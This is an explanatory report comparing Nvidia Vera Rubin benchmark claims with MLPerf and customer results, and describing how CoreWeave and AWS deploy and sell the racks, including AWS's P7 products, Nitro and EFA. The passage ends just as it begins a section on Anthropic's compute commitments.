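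The switches are dense enough to need liquid cooling themselves. Nvidia says a full rack of them has a capacity of 1.64 million gigabits per second, which works out to 16 switches. CoreWeave says in a technical post that the design supports more than 120,000 GPUs, and in a press release it refers to "hundreds of thousands". Both figures describe how large the network could grow, not how many GPUs CoreWeave has installed.

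Once a rack has passed, CoreWeave adds it to the pool of machines available to customers. Its scheduling software tracks which GPUs share an NVLink connection and tries to keep each job inside one rack. A second program, SUNK, uses the capacity that jobs leave idle. It can also move GPUs from training to inference when more users arrive, then move them back. A storage layer keeps copies of training data close to the racks so that GPUs don't have to wait for files. Where customers share the infrastructure, separate Nvidia processors called BlueField-4 handle security and storage traffic and help keep each customer's data separate.

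### What Mission Control does

CoreWeave's Mission Control software connects these parts and monitors the racks after customers start using them. It combines readings from Racky, Valvey and the lifecycle programs with fault reports from Nvidia's chips.

When a node (one computer within the rack, normally a compute tray) becomes unhealthy, Mission Control detects this and starts replacing it. A training job would then normally restart from its last saved copy. The software also looks for "stragglers", GPUs that still work but have slowed down. These can waste more computing time than outright failures, because they hold up every other GPU in a training job without any visible failure.

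CoreWeave's staff have two main views of the racks. One is a live diagram of each rack that shows the temperature and NVLink status of its parts. The other counts the healthy GPUs across the whole fleet and the racks that can accept new work. The rack count is the one that matters commercially, because CoreWeave can't rent out a rack that is waiting for a part.

Most of this account comes from CoreWeave, which is selling the service. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, an outside review of cloud providers, gave the company its top rating and found that its GPU clusters met all the test criteria, but the tests were on earlier hardware. CoreWeave hasn't published how often its Vera Rubin racks fail or how long repairs take, and those figures would be more useful to a customer than a list of features.

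### The DeepSeek-R1 test in July

CoreWeave ran the first published speed test on a Vera Rubin rack, using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, and running it creates heavy traffic between GPUs, which makes it a reasonable test of NVLink. CoreWeave reported that the rack produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as GB200, the first of the two Blackwell racks, when both answered each user at the same speed.

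Most of the test settings come from Ibarra and colleagues. Each user received about 150 tokens per second, roughly 50% faster than the "fast mode" that leading AI companies were selling in July. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, with no follow-up questions. CoreWeave counted only the output tokens, but it counted the power used by all the GPUs, including those reading the input.

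CoreWeave used the four-bit NVFP4 format on both machines, with Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo software, and turned on the main techniques for speeding up inference:

- Multi-token prediction, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks the guesses together, which is faster than producing them one by one.
- Separate GPUs for reading the prompt and for writing the answer, because the first job is limited mainly by arithmetic and the second mainly by memory speed.
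- Wide expert parallelism, which spreads the model's sub-networks over many GPUs.

CoreWeave's product page lists the GB200 result as 80,000 tokens per second per megawatt, so Vera Rubin's should be about 800,000. If each user receives 150 tokens per second, one megawatt would serve about 530 users at once on GB200 and 5,300 on Vera Rubin.

The tenfold lead depends heavily on the baseline. CoreWeave compared Vera Rubin with GB200 results from 2025, and GB200's software has improved a lot since then. Ibarra and colleagues redid the comparison with their own July 2026 measurements of Blackwell, adjusted to count power in the same way. The table shows Vera Rubin's lead in output tokens per megawatt.

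| Tokens per second for each user | Lead over GB200 with 2025 software | Lead over GB300 with July 2026 software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up to 100 | under 3 at the slow end | about 2 |
| 150 | about 10 | between 2 and 4 |
| 200 | about 6 | about 4 |
| 300 | GB200 can't reach this speed | 5.4 |
| 350 | GB200 can't reach this speed | GB300 can't reach this speed |

Vera Rubin's lead over Blackwell changes with response speed because of how GPUs share work among users. Each time a GPU reads the model from memory, it can use that reading for many users at once. If users accept slow answers, the operator can put hundreds of them in one batch, and Blackwell does well. Faster answers leave less time for each step, so the batch has to shrink and each reading serves fewer users. Blackwell has to shrink its batches sooner than Vera Rubin, which has faster memory. Near Blackwell's speed limit, the ratio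 can become enormous simply because Blackwell is producing almost nothing. Ibarra and colleagues discount the 5.4 ratio at 300 tokens for this reason, although they also use it as their headline figure.

They also estimated that owning and running a Vera Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, against $1.84 for GB200 and $2.36 for GB300. On these estimates, each token is nearly eight times cheaper at 150 tokens per second compared with 2025 software. Compared with GB200 on current software, it is about 1.5 times cheaper at up to 100 tokens per second and three times cheaper at 200 to 250. In January Nvidia claimed a saving of up to ten times, though for a different model. The newer estimates suggest that a company already running well-tuned Blackwell racks should expect a much smaller saving.

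CoreWeave also tested under conditions that may have lowered Vera Rubin's results. The rack was one of Dell's engineering samples and had no network connection to other racks. DeepSeek-R1 is small by the standards of mid-2026, and Vera Rubin's extra memory should help more with larger models and longer conversations. The software was also new. CoreWeave says its GB200 results improved substantially in the months after it first installed those machines, and it expects the same with Vera Rubin.

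CoreWeave appears to have left some of the chip's features unused. Nvidia's 50-petaflop rating depends on the chip dropping two of every four values in some calculations, and Ibarra and colleagues see no sign that CoreWeave used this feature. Nvidia hasn't published data on how much it reduces accuracy. If the loss is small, a software update could make the same racks faster.

The Vera Rubin figures came from CoreWeave, and Ibarra and colleagues did not verify them. Nvidia, which had worked with CoreWeave for months to get the rack running, promoted the result on its site. CoreWeave's post also cites three unnamed companies that "expect" similar gains in cybersecurity, coding and search. These are forecasts by prospective users, so they don't help confirm the measured result.

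### What Cognition measured

Cognition makes Devin, an AI agent that writes software. It was CoreWeave's first customer for a Vera Rubin cluster and started running it in early September, according to Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*. Cognition then ran what CoreWeave called the first inference benchmark by a customer on the new platform.

Cognition reported up to 4.8 times the total token throughput of GB200 when running its SWE-2 model for inference. In reinforcement learning, it reported 3.8 times GB200's output-token throughput, which iXBT.com gives as a per-GPU figure.

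Total throughput counts the tokens that the model reads as well as those it writes, while output throughput counts only those it writes. A coding agent reads far more than it writes, because it reads through files, error messages and its own earlier steps before changing a few lines. Output throughput is the natural measure for reinforcement learning, because much of the time goes into generating attempts at a task. The model attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely.

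These results are more useful to a prospective customer than the July test because Cognition used its own current model on the kind of work it does every day, and it pays for the machines. But it released the figures as part of its supplier's product launch, so it has an interest in how they look. It left out most of the test conditions, including the response speed, the length of the inputs and the version of the software on the GB200 machine. The "up to" 4.8 figure is presumably the best of several settings.

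CoreWeave's head of product and engineering, Chen Goldberg, said the gains could let Cognition run more Devin sessions on each GPU and lower the cost of each session without slowing it down. Her comment suggests the two machines ran at similar response speeds, but similar speed isn't a published test condition.

### How 10 and 4.8 can both be right

CoreWeave measured per megawatt and Cognition apparently compared equal numbers of GPUs, but converting the two results to the same unit widens the gap between them. A Vera Rubin rack draws more power than a Blackwell rack, so its lead per megawatt is always smaller than its lead per rack. The cost estimates from Ibarra and colleagues imply that the tenfold lead CoreWeave measured per megawatt was about 15 times per GPU. Cognition's 4.8 times per GPU would be about three times per megawatt.

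The explanation must therefore lie in the other differences, which are the models, response speeds, kinds of tokens counted and software. In an example with invented numbers, an old rack draws 100 kW and a new one draws 150 kW.

| Invented test | Old rack, tokens/s | New rack, tokens/s | Lead per rack | Lead per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: fast answers, old rack on last year's software | 10,000 | 150,000 | 15 | 10 |
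| A again, with the old rack's software updated | 30,000 | 150,000 | 5 | 3.3 |
| B: another model, slower answers, current software | 50,000 | 240,000 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

The new rack is the same machine in all three rows. Its output doesn't change between the first two rows, but a better program on the old rack reduces the new rack's lead by two thirds. In test B, both racks produce more tokens because users accept slower answers, and the old rack gains more from this than the new one.

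A threefold improvement from software is plausible. Nvidia reported in April that the cloud company Nebius had got up to 2.7 times as many tokens out of GB300 racks as in their first submissions six months earlier, on a test also using DeepSeek-R1. The hardware and its power supply had stayed the same.

Nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the actual gap, because Cognition hasn't published its settings. A customer using another model should expect a different result, and would do best to rent one rack of each kind for a week and run its own work on both.

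### MLPerf's results from September

MLPerf is the closest thing the industry has to a standard test. MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and laboratories, sets the models, the accuracy each system must reach and the time limits. Companies run the tests themselves and submit the results for review. The Vera Rubin results therefore come from Nvidia, which sells the system, but Nvidia didn't set the test's rules alone.

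The September round of MLPerf Inference included DeepSeek-R1, so it is a useful check on the July test. Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the results. In the offline test, the system processes requests with no time limit. The server test allows 80 milliseconds per token, so each user gets at least 12.5 tokens a second, and the interactive test allows 15 milliseconds, or about 67 tokens a second. The table shows thousands of tokens per second for one rack of 72 GPUs. For Blackwell, the offline and server figures are the combined results for four racks, divided by four.

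| DeepSeek-R1 test | Vera Rubin | GB300 | GB200 | Lead over GB300 | Lead over GB200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | 1,183 | 676 | 523 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Server | 1,176 | 507 | 400 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Interactive | 653 | 260 | 240 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

These leads are far below ten even though the model is the same. They are also per rack, and would be smaller per megawatt because a Vera Rubin rack uses more power. At Supermicro's 227 kW for a Vera Rubin rack and Microsoft's 140 kW for a Blackwell rack, the interactive lead of 2.7 over GB200 is about 1.7 per megawatt. This is a rough estimate because both power figures are for planning.

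The two tests are consistent. MLPerf's strictest speed requirement is less than half the speed at which CoreWeave found a tenfold lead for Vera Rubin, and the Blackwell machines in MLPerf ran software with another year of development. At low speeds, Vera Rubin's lead was less than threefold even against the 2025 baseline.

Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* gives Vera Rubin a headline lead of "up to 3.7x" over GB300 in this round. That figure matches the result of the interactive test on Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images as well as text. Without a time limit, the lead on that model was 1.8x. All the Vera Rubin entries were "previews", MLPerf's category for systems that aren't yet generally on sale. CoreWeave's entries in Nvidia's tables were for Blackwell machines.

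### Agents and training in November

A newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, simulates AI agents doing programming and office tasks. Half of the extended conversations start with more than about 30,000 tokens of context, and by the 300th response the typical length is about 200,000 tokens. The test also checks whether the agents make the right tool calls, so that a company can't gain speed by degrading the model.

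Nvidia (2026) reported more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt of GB300 on Kimi K3, a very large open model from Moonshot, with each user getting at least 50 tokens a second. This supports the expectation that Vera Rubin does better with big models and long inputs. Nvidia also published the settings, which show how unusual the comparison is:

| Kimi K3 test | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
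| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power, kW | 100.9 | 60 |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |

The GB300 system was handling one request per GPU, while Vera Rubin was handling 32. GB300 was therefore probably near its limit at this speed, where the ratios between systems become very large. It was also running about 12% faster for each user than Vera Rubin, so a setting closer to 50 tokens might have let it serve more users and narrowed the gap a little. Answers took longer to begin on Vera Rubin, where the slowest tenth of requests took at least 4.7 seconds to produce a first token, compared with 2.3 seconds on GB300.

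The power figures don't seem to exaggerate Vera Rubin's advantage. They work out to 227 kW for a full Vera Rubin rack, exactly Supermicro's number, but only 90 kW for a full GB300 rack, well below the 140 kW Microsoft allows for. Nvidia puts Vera Rubin's lead over GB300 at five to ten times per kilowatt across the three models tested. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result for Kimi K3, but the Vera Rubin result was still provisional in mid-November.

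The gains are much smaller for training. Nvidia (2026) compared Vera Rubin with GB300 on the seven tests in the November round of MLPerf Training, which measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. Per GPU, Vera Rubin was 2 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model, and between 1.4 and 1.6 times as fast on the other six. With 1,024 GPUs, Vera Rubin finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 4.14 minutes and GB300 in 8.03.

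In January Nvidia claimed that Vera Rubin would need a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell for training. Part of the gap between that claim and the test results comes from the baseline. In an earlier round GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200, so a twofold lead over GB300 might be about threefold over GB200. That is still less than fourfold, but Nvidia's claim was for a far larger model than any in the test.

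In the reinforcement learning test, one of the seven, the lead was only 1.4 times, while Cognition had measured 3.8 times on similar work. But Cognition was comparing with GB200 and counted only how fast the model wrote its attempts. MLPerf times the whole process, including scoring and model updates, which may speed up less.

The training round also tested the network between racks, which the July test had not, because a cluster of 1,024 GPUs takes up at least 15 racks. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reported that going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut the time from 16 minutes to about four, which is 97% of the ideal speed-up. This is good evidence for a cluster of this size, but weak evidence for one of 100,000 GPUs, where some part will nearly always be broken. CoreWeave also took part in the round, but Koparkar doesn't specify which machines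 it used.

### Has anyone outside the business tested them?

Few tests come from people who neither sell the chips nor rent them out. The closest are from SemiAnalysis, which made its own measurements of Blackwell but had to rely on CoreWeave's data for Vera Rubin. In July, it was still waiting for access to a Vera Rubin machine. Nvidia had promised to submit results to SemiAnalysis's public benchmark by the end of September.

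In August, Nvidia made its largest claim so far, based on its own run of AgentX, SemiAnalysis's new test for AI agents. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Vera Rubin does up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that its cost per token is up to 35 times lower. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results. The cost figure is surprising because in SemiAnalysis's July estimates, the cost saving was always slightly smaller than the gain per megawatt, since a Vera Rubin GPU costs more per hour to own and run. Nvidia may have taken the two maximums from different response speeds or assumed different prices.

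By November, Koparkar was saying that Vera Rubin leads on two independent benchmarks, AgentX and AgentPerf, the latter from the firm Artificial Analysis, but gave no figures. An independently designed test is better than one Nvidia designed, but if Nvidia runs it, Nvidia's choice of settings still matters.

The September MLPerf results and Cognition's measurements are probably the best guide for a company budgeting now. They suggest that one Vera Rubin rack can replace roughly two to five Blackwell racks for inference, depending on the model and the response speed. Larger gains seem realistic mainly for very fast answers or very long agent sessions. At 350 tokens per second per user, no ratio can be calculated, because only Vera Rubin could run at that speed in SemiAnalysis's comparison.

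### What CoreWeave has sold since October

CoreWeave announced the service on 1 October at its conference in San Francisco, with Cognition as the first customer. Companies that already rent GB200 or GB300 racks from CoreWeave can manage the new ones with the same tools. Goldberg said the company's engineering aimed to let customers put a new type of rack into production within days. That would be much faster than CoreWeave's own start, which took three months from its validated rack in June to Cognition's cluster in September, though the first rack was only a sample.

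The October release also included Vera CPUs without GPUs. *Nvidia and CoreWeave rethink agentic AI infrastructure* (Gayton, 2026) links this to the growing amount of ordinary computing that agents need. When an agent like Devin writes a program, it has to run the program to see whether it works. For safety, it does this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty or malicious program can't damage anything else. Sandboxes run on CPUs, and if there are too few of them, expensive GPUs wait for the results.

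According to iXBT.com, a CPU rack holds up to 128 Vera processors with 11,264 cores and can run more than 11,000 sandboxes at once, about one per core. CoreWeave says a sandbox starts more than three times as fast as on x86 processors. Another cloud company, DeepInfra, found a smaller advantage for the Vera CPU in a test based on its own agent service. Compared with other CPUs, Vera could run up to 1.6 times as many agents at the same quality and coordinate them up to 2.2 times as fast, according to Nvidia. DeepInfra got early access to the chip through Nvidia but designed the test itself.

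CoreWeave doesn't appear to have published a price for Vera Rubin or the size of Cognition's cluster. Its June post invited companies to fill in a form and discuss capacity and timing, which is normal for machines that providers tend to rent out by the rack under long contracts. SemiAnalysis estimates the owner's costs at $3.57 per GPU-hour, which comes to about $257 an hour for a rack, or $2.25 million a year. CoreWeave would have to charge more than that to make a profit and to cover the hours when a rack is empty or under repair.

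Few other customers have identified themselves. Jane Street, a trading firm that already uses CoreWeave for its research, said in June that it planned to work with CoreWeave on Vera Rubin and hoped for faster training runs. CoreWeave says that nine of the ten leading developers of large AI models use its cloud, but that figure covers all its hardware, most of which is older.

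## What did Amazon promise, and what does it now sell?

At the start of 2026, Amazon Web Services was one of eight cloud providers on Nvidia's list. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, made a general statement without giving a quantity, site or month. Amazon then ordered about a million Nvidia GPUs and announced plans for two million more, without disclosing how many of them will be Rubin. On 1 December, it put two Vera Rubin products on general sale.

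### A million GPUs, then two million more

The first large order became public in March, at Nvidia's GTC conference. AWS (2026) announced that, starting in 2026, it would add more than a million Nvidia GPUs, including Blackwell and Rubin models, to its regions, the groups of data centers around the world from which it rents out computing. According to The American Bazaar, Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president responsible for business with the largest cloud companies, told Reuters that the sales would begin that year and continue through 2027.

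This was much firmer than anything Amazon had said in January. AWS confirmed that it had placed an order, according to Techzine. The companies did not disclose the terms, but Buck said the deal included Nvidia's Spectrum network chips and the Groq inference chips Nvidia had released that week, as well as GPUs.

The million GPUs may include some much smaller processors. In the same post, AWS announced an upcoming service based on the RTX PRO 4500, a Blackwell GPU for graphics, video and lighter AI work. AWS didn't say whether such GPUs count toward the total, but its wording allows it. A count of "Nvidia GPUs" is a poor measure of computing power unless the company also names the models.

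In August, Amazon announced plans for an "additional" 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, because demand had exceeded its March expectations. If "additional" is taken literally, the two plans total more than 3 million GPUs by the end of 2028. They overlap in 2027, when AWS should be receiving GPUs under both. In its list of key points, Amazon wrote that AWS "will deploy" the 2 million, but in the full text it wrote that AWS "plans to deploy" them. The second wording is safer to rely on, since Amazon didn't mention a signed order this time.

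Neither company has published how many of the 2 million GPUs will be Vera Rubin. StorageReview's *AWS and NVIDIA to Deploy 2 Million More GPUs in 2027-2028* lists Blackwell Ultra (the chip in GB300), Rubin and Rubin Ultra in the plan, but doesn't give a number for each. Nvidia still plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027, so that chip could make up much of the 2028 deliveries.

As an upper limit, if all 2 million were standard Rubin GPUs in NVL72 racks, they would fill about 27,800 racks and need 5 gigawatts by Nvidia's planning figure, or 8.7 by Supermicro's. Spread evenly over two years, that is 250,000 GPUs a quarter. Judging by its Vera Rubin revenue, Nvidia shipped somewhere between 158,000 and 316,000 Rubin GPUs to all its customers in the quarter to October. AWS alone could take a whole quarter's output at that rate, so the plan only makes sense if Nvidia's production keeps growing quickly.

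The August announcement also includes a plan for AWS and Nvidia to build "AI factories" (Nvidia's term for data centers devoted to AI) with 100,000 GPUs for the U.S. government. They would handle federal and national security work classified at Impact Level 6 and above, among the most sensitive categories. Amazon includes AI factories in the 2 million, so the 100,000 are probably part of that number, though it doesn't say so directly. It doesn't give a date or a GPU model for them.

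### Missing in July, on sale in December

In July, Nvidia published a list of clouds with running Vera Rubin racks. AWS wasn't on it, or on the updated list in November, and neither company appears to have explained why. AWS also doesn't seem to have announced a public preview or the arrival of its first rack, so outsiders can't follow its progress during the year as they can with Microsoft or CoreWeave.

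AWS must have had racks for some time before the launch. Kerravala reported that hyperscalers were taking about a month to bring Vera Rubin into production. If AWS took that long, it had production systems by about the beginning of November.

AWS launched the machines at re:Invent, Amazon's annual conference in Las Vegas. Buck (2026) announced the launch for Nvidia in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, and Garman presented the machines in his keynote the same day. Oracle and Google had reached general availability by mid-November, so AWS was at most a few weeks behind them. AWS also overtook Microsoft, which was still offering only a preview in late November.

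### The two P7 products

AWS rents out computers through EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud). An "UltraServer" is a group of instances whose GPUs share a fast connection, in this case NVLink. The P7-VeraRubin UltraServer is Amazon's version of the NVL72 rack. The P7-Rubin instance has eight GPUs and appears to be Amazon's version of the smaller HGX Rubin NVL8.

| | P7-VeraRubin UltraServer | P7-Rubin instance |
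| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubin GPUs | 72 | 8 |
| First region | US East (N. Virginia) | US West (Oregon) |
| Way of buying | Capacity Blocks | Capacity Blocks |
| Size of model AWS has in mind | several trillion parameters | up to about 1 trillion |
| GPU compute | 2.3 times P6e-GB300 | 2.6 times P6-B300 |
| GPU memory bandwidth | 2.4 times P6e-GB300 | 2 times P6-B300 |

These replace two Blackwell products, P6e-GB300 with 72 GPUs and P6-B300 with eight. The regions, purchasing method and memory figures come from AiSeek's *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026). It is a weak source because it is an automated summary of AWS's announcement, but its compute figures and intended uses match Buck's. The regions are still worth checking with AWS before planning around them.

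AWS recommends the UltraServer for running mixture-of-experts models with several trillion parameters, reasoning over long inputs and fine-tuning large models. To train a frontier model from scratch, developers would join many UltraServers into what AWS calls an UltraCluster. The smaller instance is for medium- to large-scale training and inference, including for models that handle images as well as text, and for reinforcement learning after a model's main training.

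The division is largely due to memory capacity. Eight Rubin GPUs have about 2.3 TB in total. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 0.5 TB at four bits per parameter, or 1 TB at eight bits, which leaves room for users' conversations. A model five times as large would need 2.5 TB at four bits, which is too much for eight GPUs but only an eighth of the UltraServer's 20.7 TB. Reinforcement learning suits the smaller machine because several copies of a model can generate attempts at a task in parallel, with little communication between them.

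The P7-Rubin's name leaves out "Vera", which suggests that its GPUs work with x86 processors, as they can in Nvidia's own eight-GPU design. The UltraServer's Superchips include Vera CPUs. Amazon said in August that servers based on Vera CPUs were also coming to AWS, and Buck wrote in December that the companies were still working on this. AWS therefore can't yet offer an equivalent to the CPU-only racks that CoreWeave announced in October.

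### Buying time on them

Customers can reserve both products through Capacity Blocks. They book machines for a set period and pay the full price up front, and that price doesn't change afterward, according to AWS's launch announcement, *New Amazon EC2 P6e-GB200 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs*. This suits a training run of known length but is less convenient for a service that has to answer users all year, because the company has to keep finding new blocks.

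Neither Buck nor AiSeek gives a price. SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack costs about $257 an hour to own and run, or roughly $86,000 for two weeks, before any profit. Amazon's costs may differ because AWS buys in enormous quantities and uses its own network hardware.

The UltraServer is easier to buy than its predecessor was at the same stage. A year earlier, AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025) announced that predecessor's general availability and directed customers to a sales representative. But a standard reservation doesn't guarantee that a machine is available, and AWS hasn't disclosed how many Vera Rubin systems it has installed.

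Each product started in a single region, on opposite sides of the United States. For now, a company that wants to train a model on UltraServers and run it on P7-Rubin instances would have to move the model and data between Virginia and Oregon. Companies that must keep data in Europe or Asia can't use either region.

Availability will probably expand within months. P6-B300 also started in Oregon alone, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025). Nine months later, AWS (2026) listed six regions for it, including Seoul, Hyderabad and São Paulo. The UltraServer may reach new regions more slowly, since fewer data centers can power and cool it.

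AWS also offers both products in its AI Factories, which it installs in the data centers of customers with strict rules about where their data may go. AiSeek gives no delivery times for these installations, and the customer would have to provide a suitable building.

### What Amazon builds around Nvidia's design

AWS keeps Nvidia's GPUs and the NVLink connections between them, but replaces much of the hardware that links them to the rest of the data center. The companies settled this arrangement before Vera Rubin's launch. Describing their partnership at re:Invent in December 2025, Nvidia wrote that AWS had already installed many racks based on MGX, Nvidia's standard rack architecture, and that Vera Rubin would work with two of Amazon's own systems, Nitro and the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA).

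**Nitro** is a set of cards, chips and software that handles security and virtualization, the division of physical computers into virtual machines. On a conventional cloud server, the program that divides the machine, called a hypervisor, runs on the main processor with the software for network and storage traffic, which leaves less processor time for the customer's work. AWS moved most of these jobs to separate cards and kept only a small hypervisor on the main processor. AWS says this gives the customer "practically all" of the machine's computing power and memory.

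The same separation helps with security. AWS says it designed Nitro so that nobody, including its own staff, can reach a customer's data or programs. This matters to an AI developer because the parameters of a frontier model may have cost billions of dollars to produce and could be copied onto a few disks. AWS also says it encrypts data by default, including traffic between machines, and can install updates while a system keeps running. Avoiding a restart saves a lot of computing time on a rack where 72 GPUs may be working on one job.

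CoreWeave uses Nvidia's BlueField-4 processors for similar purposes. AWS doesn't need to buy that part of Nvidia's design, and its customers get the same security system on a Vera Rubin machine as on any other recent EC2 instance. Garman said companies run Nvidia GPUs on AWS partly for this reason and partly because they already keep their data and other software there.

**EFA** is Amazon's network for connecting GPUs in different machines. It does the job that Nvidia's InfiniBand or Spectrum-X Ethernet does at CoreWeave. In ordinary networking, the operating system handles each message and copies it along the way. EFA saves time in large training runs by letting a program hand data straight to the network card, which can read it directly from the GPU's memory.

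P7 uses a new version of EFA that runs on the seventh generation of Nitro cards. Garman said that a Nitro v7 card carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the previous card, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*. AiSeek gives the network bandwidth of a whole UltraServer as up to 115.2 terabits per second. The two figures agree if each GPU has the equivalent of one card:

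72 GPUs × 1.6 terabits per second = 115.2 terabits per second

AWS's *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025) lists 28.8 terabits per second for the 72 GPUs in the oldest Blackwell UltraServer. That is 0.4 per GPU, a quarter of the new figure. P6-B300 has 6.4 terabits per second for eight GPUs, or 0.8 each, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances*. If P7-Rubin also gets 1.6 per GPU, it has twice the network bandwidth per GPU of P6-B300, its predecessor.

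These figures are in bits, while Nvidia states NVLink's speed in bytes, of eight bits each, and adds up the traffic in both directions. Counted that way, EFA gives each Rubin GPU about 0.4 TB/s, less than a seventh of NVLink's 3 TB/s.

Amazon's network nominally gives each GPU the same bandwidth as Spectrum-X at CoreWeave, 1,600 gigabits per second. Whether it performs as well in practice is harder to judge, because actual speed also depends on how well a network handles many machines sending data at once and how fast it handles small messages. Garman said that Nitro v7 handles 50% more packets per second than the previous card and passes messages at ten times the rate. He also claimed "leading performance" for EFA in inference, compared with other clouds where customers share the infrastructure, but Haranas's account includes no test results to support this. A training benchmark on several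 hundred P7 UltraServers would be much better evidence.

Amazon's separate network also requires extra work to make Nvidia's software support it. In March AWS announced that NIXL, an Nvidia library, could run over EFA. NIXL moves a model's KV cache from the GPUs that process a prompt to the GPUs that generate the answer, a step that several of the fastest inference setups depend on. In November AWS added Dynamo, the Nvidia software that coordinates this process, to one of its managed services. CoreWeave had used Dynamo in its July speed test, so AWS customers can now use some of the same tools.

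AWS hasn't dropped Nvidia's networking entirely. Its March deal includes Spectrum chips, and StorageReview reported in August that the two companies were working on Spectrum networking for large training clusters. The companies don't appear to have explained how this would fit with EFA. Garman has so far described the P7 UltraServers only as using EFA.

### Five times Blackwell, or 2.3 times?

In January Nvidia advertised Rubin as five times as fast as Blackwell for inference. AWS says its UltraServer has only 2.3 times the GPU compute of the Blackwell system it replaces. The figures differ probably because Nvidia compared Rubin's highest rating with GB200, while AWS compared a more conservative rating with the newer GB300.

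Four peak speeds are enough to test this, each for one GPU in four-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's specifications give both Rubin figures, 50 petaflops for inference when the chip skips zeros (sparse) and 35 when it doesn't (dense). The two Blackwell figures, both dense, can be calculated from AWS's pages. AWS lists a GB200 UltraServer at 360 petaflops in an eight-bit format, or 5 for each of its 72 GPUs. Blackwell is twice as fast in four-bit arithmetic, so the GB200 figure is 10 petaflops. AWS rates GB300 at 1.5 times GB200's four-bit speed, which makes 15.

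| Rating used for one Rubin GPU | Compared with GB200 (10 petaflops) | Compared with GB300 (15 petaflops) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 petaflops, skipping some zeros | 5 | 3.3 |
| 35 petaflops, dense | 3.5 | 2.3 |

Nvidia's claim is at the top left and AWS's is at the bottom right. Changing the Blackwell machine accounts for a factor of 1.5, and changing the Rubin rating accounts for a factor of about 1.4. Multiplied together, these factors explain the difference between AWS's 2.3 and Nvidia's 5.

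This is an inference, because AWS hasn't published its calculation, but it is a strong one. AWS also used dense figures in its earlier Blackwell comparisons, and the claim for the smaller product, P7-Rubin, fits too. If P7-Rubin's GPUs have the same 35 petaflops, a 2.6-fold lead puts the GPUs in P6-B300 at about 13.5 petaflops each. That is slightly below GB300, as expected, because GPUs in eight-GPU servers usually run at lower power than those in liquid-cooled racks.

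The memory figures support the explanation for the UltraServer but leave the smaller machine's memory speed unclear. AWS claims 2.4 times the bandwidth of GB300 for the UltraServer, which matches Nvidia's final specification of 19.2 TB/s. For the eight-GPU P7-Rubin, it claims only twice the bandwidth of P6-B300, even though GB300 and P6-B300 use the same generation of GPU. Either AWS rounded the number down or P7-Rubin's memory is slower, at around 16 TB/s.

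Rubin's lead is smaller than these ratios for customers who need higher precision. In 16-bit formats, Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 4 petaflops, about 1.6 times the roughly 2.5 petaflops a Blackwell GPU reaches.

Garman also claimed that the new UltraServers' actual performance, as opposed to their peak rating, is 2.5 times that of GB300 for inference and nearly twice for training. Haranas doesn't report which models AWS tested or how. The figures are still believable because they are close to Nvidia's MLPerf results for large mixture-of-experts models, which showed speedups of 2.5 times for interactive inference and 2 times for training.

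Buck gave a far larger number for Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released at the same conference. In Nvidia's first tests, Vera Rubin ran Ergo ten times as fast as GB300 did "with high interactivity", meaning when users get fast answers, the conditions that favor Vera Rubin most.

A company that already rents GB300 machines would do best to plan with Garman's figures and compare them with the price it is offered. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Vera Rubin GPU costs its owner about 1.5 times as much per hour as a GB300 GPU. If AWS prices them in the same proportion, a customer would pay about 40% less per token and a little under 25% less for a given training run. If the new UltraServer costs more than 2.5 times as much per hour as the GB300 one, a customer that doesn't need the extra speed or memory would save money by staying on GB300. The fivefold figure matters mainly to customers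 still on GB200, and only if their models stay accurate in four-bit arithmetic with some of the values left out.

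## Who uses and pays for the chips, and what ties the buyers to Nvidia?

Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out much of what they buy, so much of the money for Vera Rubin must come from AI developers. A few developers have signed most of the very large contracts. Nvidia has invested in some of those developers and in CoreWeave, which has led critics to ask how much of the demand Nvidia is funding itself.

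### The developers behind the orders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest developer to follow because it filed to go public in autumn 2026 and had to disclose its contracts. By 10 November it had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September.

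The Microsoft and Amazon figures below are contractual minimums from the 2 November version of Anthropic's IPO filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The other figures come from press reports and are less certain.

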